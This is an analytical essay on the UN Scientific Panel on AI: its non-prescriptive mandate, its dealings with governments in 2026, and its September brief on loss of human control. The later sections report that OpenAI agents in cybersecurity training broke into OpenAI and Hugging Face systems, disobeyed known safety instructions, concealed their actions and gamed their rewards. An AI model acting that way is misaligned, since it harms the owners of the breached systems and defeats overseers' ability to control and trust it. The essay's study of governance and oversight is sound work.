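Governments had noticed the difficulty of keeping the report "non-prescriptive" before they saw it. In the *EU Statement* (2026), published after the June session by its diplomatic service, the EEAS, the European Union asked how the Panel would tell governments that its findings clearly called for action "without overstepping its mandate". Bengio answered that the Panel makes no recommendations because they would quickly politicise its work. He gave the same answer at the launch, when a reporter asked why the Panel had not proposed an international body to examine new models before their release. The report itself does not always avoid making recommendations.

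The Panel mentions a Global Fund on AI and makes clear that Guterres proposed it. It says only that financing from many kinds of contributor, including this fund, "may help" countries pool the data, money and computing power that AI development requires. This wording is not prescriptive, since it leaves the decision to governments, but the claim is weak as science. The Panel cites no research for it and discusses neither costs nor alternatives, and the only scheme it names comes from Guterres, who recommended the Panel's members to the General Assembly.

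In a passage on chatbots and children, the Panel writes that banning minors from all generative AI would conflict with useful applications in education and health and would not protect adults. Evidence could test both claims. But the Panel then states that "legal incentives are needed" for companies to build safer systems. "Legal incentives" could mean anything from liability to tax relief, which leaves governments a wide choice, but whether to rely on law or on voluntary commitments is one of the main things governments disagree about.

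The clearest breach is in the chapter on human rights. The Panel calls a move from content moderation, which deals with individual posts, to "system architecture" the "most urgent governance shift required", and it discusses regulating the machinery of persuasion. Ressa called this the "strongest directional claim" in the report. It is hard to describe as non-prescriptive, because it ranks one policy above others and names what governments should regulate.

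The Panel also admits that evidence on whether governance instruments work in practice "remains thin", which makes it harder to justify telling governments which ones they need. It avoids this problem when discussing international standards, where it writes only that coordinated action "could mitigate risks" by preventing a race to the bottom.

Guterres is not bound by the Panel's mandate, so he could be more direct than the Panel. At the launch, he told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026).

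### The first update to the General Assembly

The resolution provides for updates to the Assembly "up to twice a year", which sets a maximum but no minimum. The first update was the session on 19 June. More than 30 delegations spoke, and each country had three minutes while each group of countries had five.

Governments were discussing a report they had not read. South Korea's representative remarked that the Co-Chairs had shared only the "skeletons". Publication was 12 days away, so governments' comments could hardly change the text. This protected the Panel's independence, but it meant that the duty to hear views could influence later work far more than it could the July report.

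Governments at the session disagreed about what they had asked the Panel to do. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, Uruguay asked whether the report would include "concrete and actionable recommendations", especially for developing countries. China also wanted practical recommendations, and Kenya and the Philippines spoke of recommendations too. Switzerland replied in effect that drafting them was not the Panel's role. In *Interactive dialogue by the co-chairs*, India's ambassador, Parvathaneni (2026), called for "strict adherence" to the mandate and warned against "policy prescription", although India had also aligned itself with the G77 statement.

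The developing countries' request is understandable, since many of them have few experts who could turn a scientific assessment into policy. But the Assembly had adopted the word "non-prescriptive" without a vote, and the Panel could not satisfy both sides. Bengio sided with India and Switzerland, whose position was also the one the text required.

### From Geneva to New York

Paragraphs 4 to 8 of the resolution deal with the Global Dialogue, where companies, researchers and civil society take part alongside governments. Ambassadors Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia co-chaired the first Dialogue, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. According to the United Nations (2026), six months of consultations had produced more than 1,500 written submissions. The programme had four themes: opportunities and implications, AI divides, safe and trustworthy AI, and human rights.

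The organisers gave the Panel a place on the first day, five days after the report came out, and the UN expected more than 30 of the 40 members to attend. The United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* records that Annalena Baerbock, the President of the General Assembly, raised one of the Panel's themes with the press. She credited the Panel's Co-Chair with saying that intelligence "always comes with power", a point Bengio had also made in New York.

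The Dialogue's formal product is a summary by its Co-Chairs. By convention, this is the chairs' own account of the discussion, and governments do not negotiate its wording. Governments could therefore welcome the Panel's report in Geneva without accepting any particular finding.

Governments may also influence the Panel. In its report, the Panel promises to take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States". Listening to governments is part of its job, but the terms of reference do not let the Dialogue assign it work, and the Panel itself decides which thematic briefs are necessary. The offer to take on new tasks gives some support to Tucker and colleagues, who question whether the Panel sets its own agenda.

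The second Dialogue will take place in New York in May 2027, alongside a UN forum on science and technology. The resolution also requires the Dialogue's Co-Chairs to hold consultations between governments on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will feed into the review of the Global Digital Compact.

In these consultations, governments will have to look for wording they can all accept, which they did not have to do in Geneva. The Panel's findings could help them, but if the consultations take place during the preparations for the Dialogue, a report published five days before the Dialogue, as in 2026, would come too late. Publishing earlier would leave the members even less than ten months to write the report.

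## The first thematic brief, September 2026

The Panel published its first thematic brief eleven weeks after the Geneva Dialogue. Whether the UN General Assembly resolution allows a brief to be published separately from the annual report depends on how one reads an awkward clause in paragraph 1, which provides for one annual "summary report including thematic briefs as it deems necessary".

On a strict reading of "including", the briefs are parts of the annual report, like chapters, and would be published with it. A looser reading lets the Panel publish them separately whenever it sees a need. The grammar favours the strict reading, because the clause provides for one report that includes the briefs. But "as it deems necessary" would then add almost nothing, since the Panel would hardly need permission to include a chapter on a particular subject.

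The loose reading has prevailed in practice. The United Nations says in its FAQ that the Panel "may also prepare" briefs on topics of its choosing. Oweke describes them as a way to inform the public between annual reports. In its July report, the Panel promised to update that report during the year "with thematic briefs addressing developments as they arise". This promise nearly reconciles the two readings, because it makes each brief an update to the annual report.

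Under the loose reading, someone could argue that briefs may recommend policies if they are separate publications, because the phrase "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" describes the summary report. The Panel has not made this argument, and the UN states in the FAQ that the Panel will not prescribe policy. The Panel must present its annual report at the Global Dialogue, but it does not have to present briefs to governments. The UN still expects the briefs to feed into the 2027 review of the Global Digital Compact.

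### What the brief covers

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* examines a single incident involving AI agents, which are software that plans and acts on its own towards a goal. Between May and July 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating on cybersecurity tasks broke into parts of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. No human directed the individual steps.

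The Panel released the brief on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly's high-level week. It was an "advance unedited version", the UN's label for a text released before editing is finished. The Panel promises to post updated versions at the same web address, with earlier versions listed below them.

In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives two explanations of what went wrong. The more obvious one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity practices and that safeguards are not keeping pace with what AI can do. The other, which the Panel considers more serious, concerns training. Developers' present methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, disobey safety instructions they are aware of and conceal their actions. In the brief,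 the members explain how training can produce such "misaligned" goals, which conflict with what people intended. For example, an agent may find a way to collect its reward without doing the task properly, or interfere with the process that awards it.

The Panel uses "loss of control" to mean that people can no longer reliably steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. The Panel does not claim that the incident reached that point. It concludes that stopping these agents does not prove that people could stop more capable ones. It does not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen.

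In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) quote the brief's passage on the worst outcomes, where the Panel writes that some experts find human marginalisation or extinction plausible, that others dismiss both as highly unlikely, and that nobody has a reliable estimate. They call this a "presumed neutral position" that serves to justify concern. But recording expert disagreement is part of the Panel's job, and the brief does it better than the July report, which left out the researchers who think AI progress has reached a plateau.

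The press release is less careful. It leaves open whether today's safeguards will work on agents that can understand them and plan around them, but then declares that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". A single incident at one company can support the first statement, but the second would need much more evidence.

### Company disclosures as "existing research"

The brief appeared about two months after the incident ended. It relies on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by METR, and wider research on misaligned agents and how to control them. The Panel, which the resolution asks to synthesise and analyse existing research, did not conduct its own investigation of the breach.

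Two of the three accounts of the incident therefore came from companies with an interest in how the public understood it. A company's disclosure is evidence, but it is hard to call it research. METR's investigation clearly is research, and METR published its report in August, before the brief. The resolution also sets no minimum number of studies and does not require peer review. The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety Principles and Procedures*, written for the international report that Bengio has also chaired, allows for some sources that are not peer-reviewed because the field moves so fast, but still calls for rigour in choosing them.

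By that standard the brief is within the mandate, though it depends heavily on METR. Without METR's investigation, the Panel would have had little more than two companies' statements about their own systems, and citing older research alongside those statements would not have made them independent. The brief's timing also fits the limited sense in which the Panel can be an early-warning system.

### Recommendations in the brief and around it

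The Panel says the brief reviews approaches from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as "possible options for decision-makers" and makes no recommendations. The passages that Tucker and colleagues quote are consistent with this. For instance, the Panel calls civil liability "one established way" to make those responsible bear some of the costs of unsafe activity, then lists the difficulties: proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and dealing with losses too large for one firm to cover. It leaves governments to decide whether to use liability. The July report's call for an "urgent governance shift" was much further from the mandate.

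The press release contains stronger language. In it, Panel member Qinghua Lu says that "we need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones". Lu doesn't name a law or say who should pass one, and an engineer could mean this as purely technical advice. Bengio has also said that members may argue for policies outside the Panel. But Lu was speaking in the Panel's own press release, where a reader can't easily tell a member's opinion from a collective finding.

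The UN's own news service then presented Lu's remark as a call by the whole 40-member Panel. Its story, republished as Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), opens by reporting that the Panel "called on Monday" for safeguards to be adapted. The story's longer quotations all come from the press release, and none is a recommendation by the Panel. The Panel is not responsible for the headline, but it could make this mistake less likely by keeping members' opinions out of its press releases, or by stating in them that the brief makes no recommendations.

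A brief can steer readers by its emphasis as well as its wording. Tucker and colleagues point out that the Panel endorses several layers of protection, because neither alignment nor technical controls are known to work perfectly, but then devotes most of its attention to those two. If they are right about the balance, the brief favours technical remedies without recommending them. They also argue that corporate liability already gives sufficient grounds for action. If the Panel wrote this, it would be taking a side on policy, which would be a bigger problem for its mandate.

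### Collective security and the non-military limit

According to the press release, the brief also suggests that AI safety may be turning into "a matter of collective security" and is no longer only a question of how companies govern themselves. At the UN, collective security usually means that states treat a threat to one of them as a concern of all and respond together, chiefly through the Security Council, which can authorise the use of force. The wording is unexpected because the Panel must keep out of the military domain.

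The remark is still within the Panel's mandate. The resolution excludes AI "for military purposes", and OpenAI was running the tests for its own purposes as a company. A civilian system can threaten international security without any army using it. SIPRI makes the same distinction in its yearbook, which covers military uses of AI in one section and the risks of civilian AI to international peace and security in another. The Panel argues only that a failure in one place can spread across borders, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to spot every pattern. It would exceed its mandate if it went on to assess how armed forces might use such agents.

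The Security Council has no such limit. On 23 September, two days after the brief came out, it held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) by New York University's Center on International Cooperation. France, which called the meeting, argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dual-use cyber, biological and chemical expertise easier to obtain. Bengio attended. A civilian assessment can therefore inform a security debate that the Panel itself could not hold.

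### Speed and scrutiny

Oweke wrote in June, before any brief existed, that briefs receive "a lower level of scientific scrutiny" than annual reports. This is a reasonable expectation, but the resolution sets no review procedure for either. The difference in scrutiny depends on what the Panel chooses to do and how much time it has.

Bengio told the Assembly how members reviewed the drafts of the July report and signed off the text. The press release for the brief attributes the findings to the Panel as a whole, but does not state who drafted the text, whether all 40 members signed it off or whether any outside expert read it before publication. The UN does not review the Panel's findings, so only the members had a duty to check the brief.

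In its submission to the UN consultation during the negotiations, the AI Policy Lab (2025) proposed a Scientific Advisory Board that would oversee the Panel and peer-review its work, along with flexible working groups for urgent issues. The Assembly did not create the board, but the Panel could still ask a few outside experts to read a draft.

In the press release, Lu's sentence about adapting safeguards appears twice within the same quotation, and the Panel's website gives the brief two slightly different titles. These are small signs of haste, but readers can infer little from them about the science. The label "unedited" likewise means that the language may change, and doesn't indicate how confident the members are in their conclusions.

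The lack of a recusal rule matters more. A brief about one named company is far more sensitive than a general report, and the Panel includes an employee of Microsoft, which has invested heavily in OpenAI, and employees of OpenAI's competitors Google DeepMind and Meta. The press release does not mention whether any of them recused themselves. The omission looked worse four days later, when Ahmed reported the Panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI.

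Publishing quickly was probably still worth the drawbacks. If the Panel had saved the subject for its annual report, governments would have waited until May 2027, some ten months after the incident ended. METR had already investigated by September, so the Panel was not the first independent body to examine the facts. The case for speed would be much weaker if a company's own account were the only source. The brief could also have included a paragraph on who wrote, read and signed it, which would have delayed publication by about an hour.

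### How governments and researchers received it

Governments were already discussing AI when the brief reached them. The Center on International Cooperation found that 128 of 194 statements in the Assembly's general debate mentioned it, compared with five delegations four years earlier. On the day of the Security Council meeting, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. The incident supported the Panel's point that such failures can cross borders.

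It is harder to show that the brief changed any government's position. At the Council, the US science adviser Michael Kratsios warned against letting international talks on AI "drift toward global governance", and the Center places China on the opposite side. The United States objected to the UN's role, as it had when the Assembly appointed the members, not to the Panel's account of the incident. The Center cites the Panel for that account, which suggests that the brief was already a common reference.

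The most detailed criticism came from Tucker and colleagues on 6 October. They ask why the Panel chose this incident for its first brief and why it treated the case as a problem of AI agents. They see it as a familiar failure of secure design and oversight. The Panel is free to choose, because the resolution lets it decide whether a brief is needed. But the choice supports the earlier complaint that its priorities follow the research interests of its best-known members, since Bengio works on this kind of risk.

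They also object that the brief shifts blame from the company to the model. They argue that the system "did exactly what it was built to do", and that harmful shortcuts followed because OpenAI gave agents a fixed goal, removed the legitimate options and left the norms weak. The two sides differ mainly over whether to focus on the company or the model. An agent that pursues its assigned goal through shortcuts nobody wanted is a standard example of what the Panel means by misalignment. In a note on terminology, the Panel also attributes such behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices about training, evaluation and deployment".

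Tucker and colleagues have a stronger case about language. In the same note, the Panel explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour and do not imply a humanlike mind. But elsewhere it writes that agents "willingly took the risk" of getting no reward in order to benefit the group. "Willingly" describes a motive, and the evidence for that motive is text the agents produced, which may not reveal why they acted as they did. The Panel could have reported the same events without the word, and could still remove it in a later version of the brief.

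The Panel's website listed no other brief at the end of September, and the Panel does not appear to have published or announced a second one by early December.
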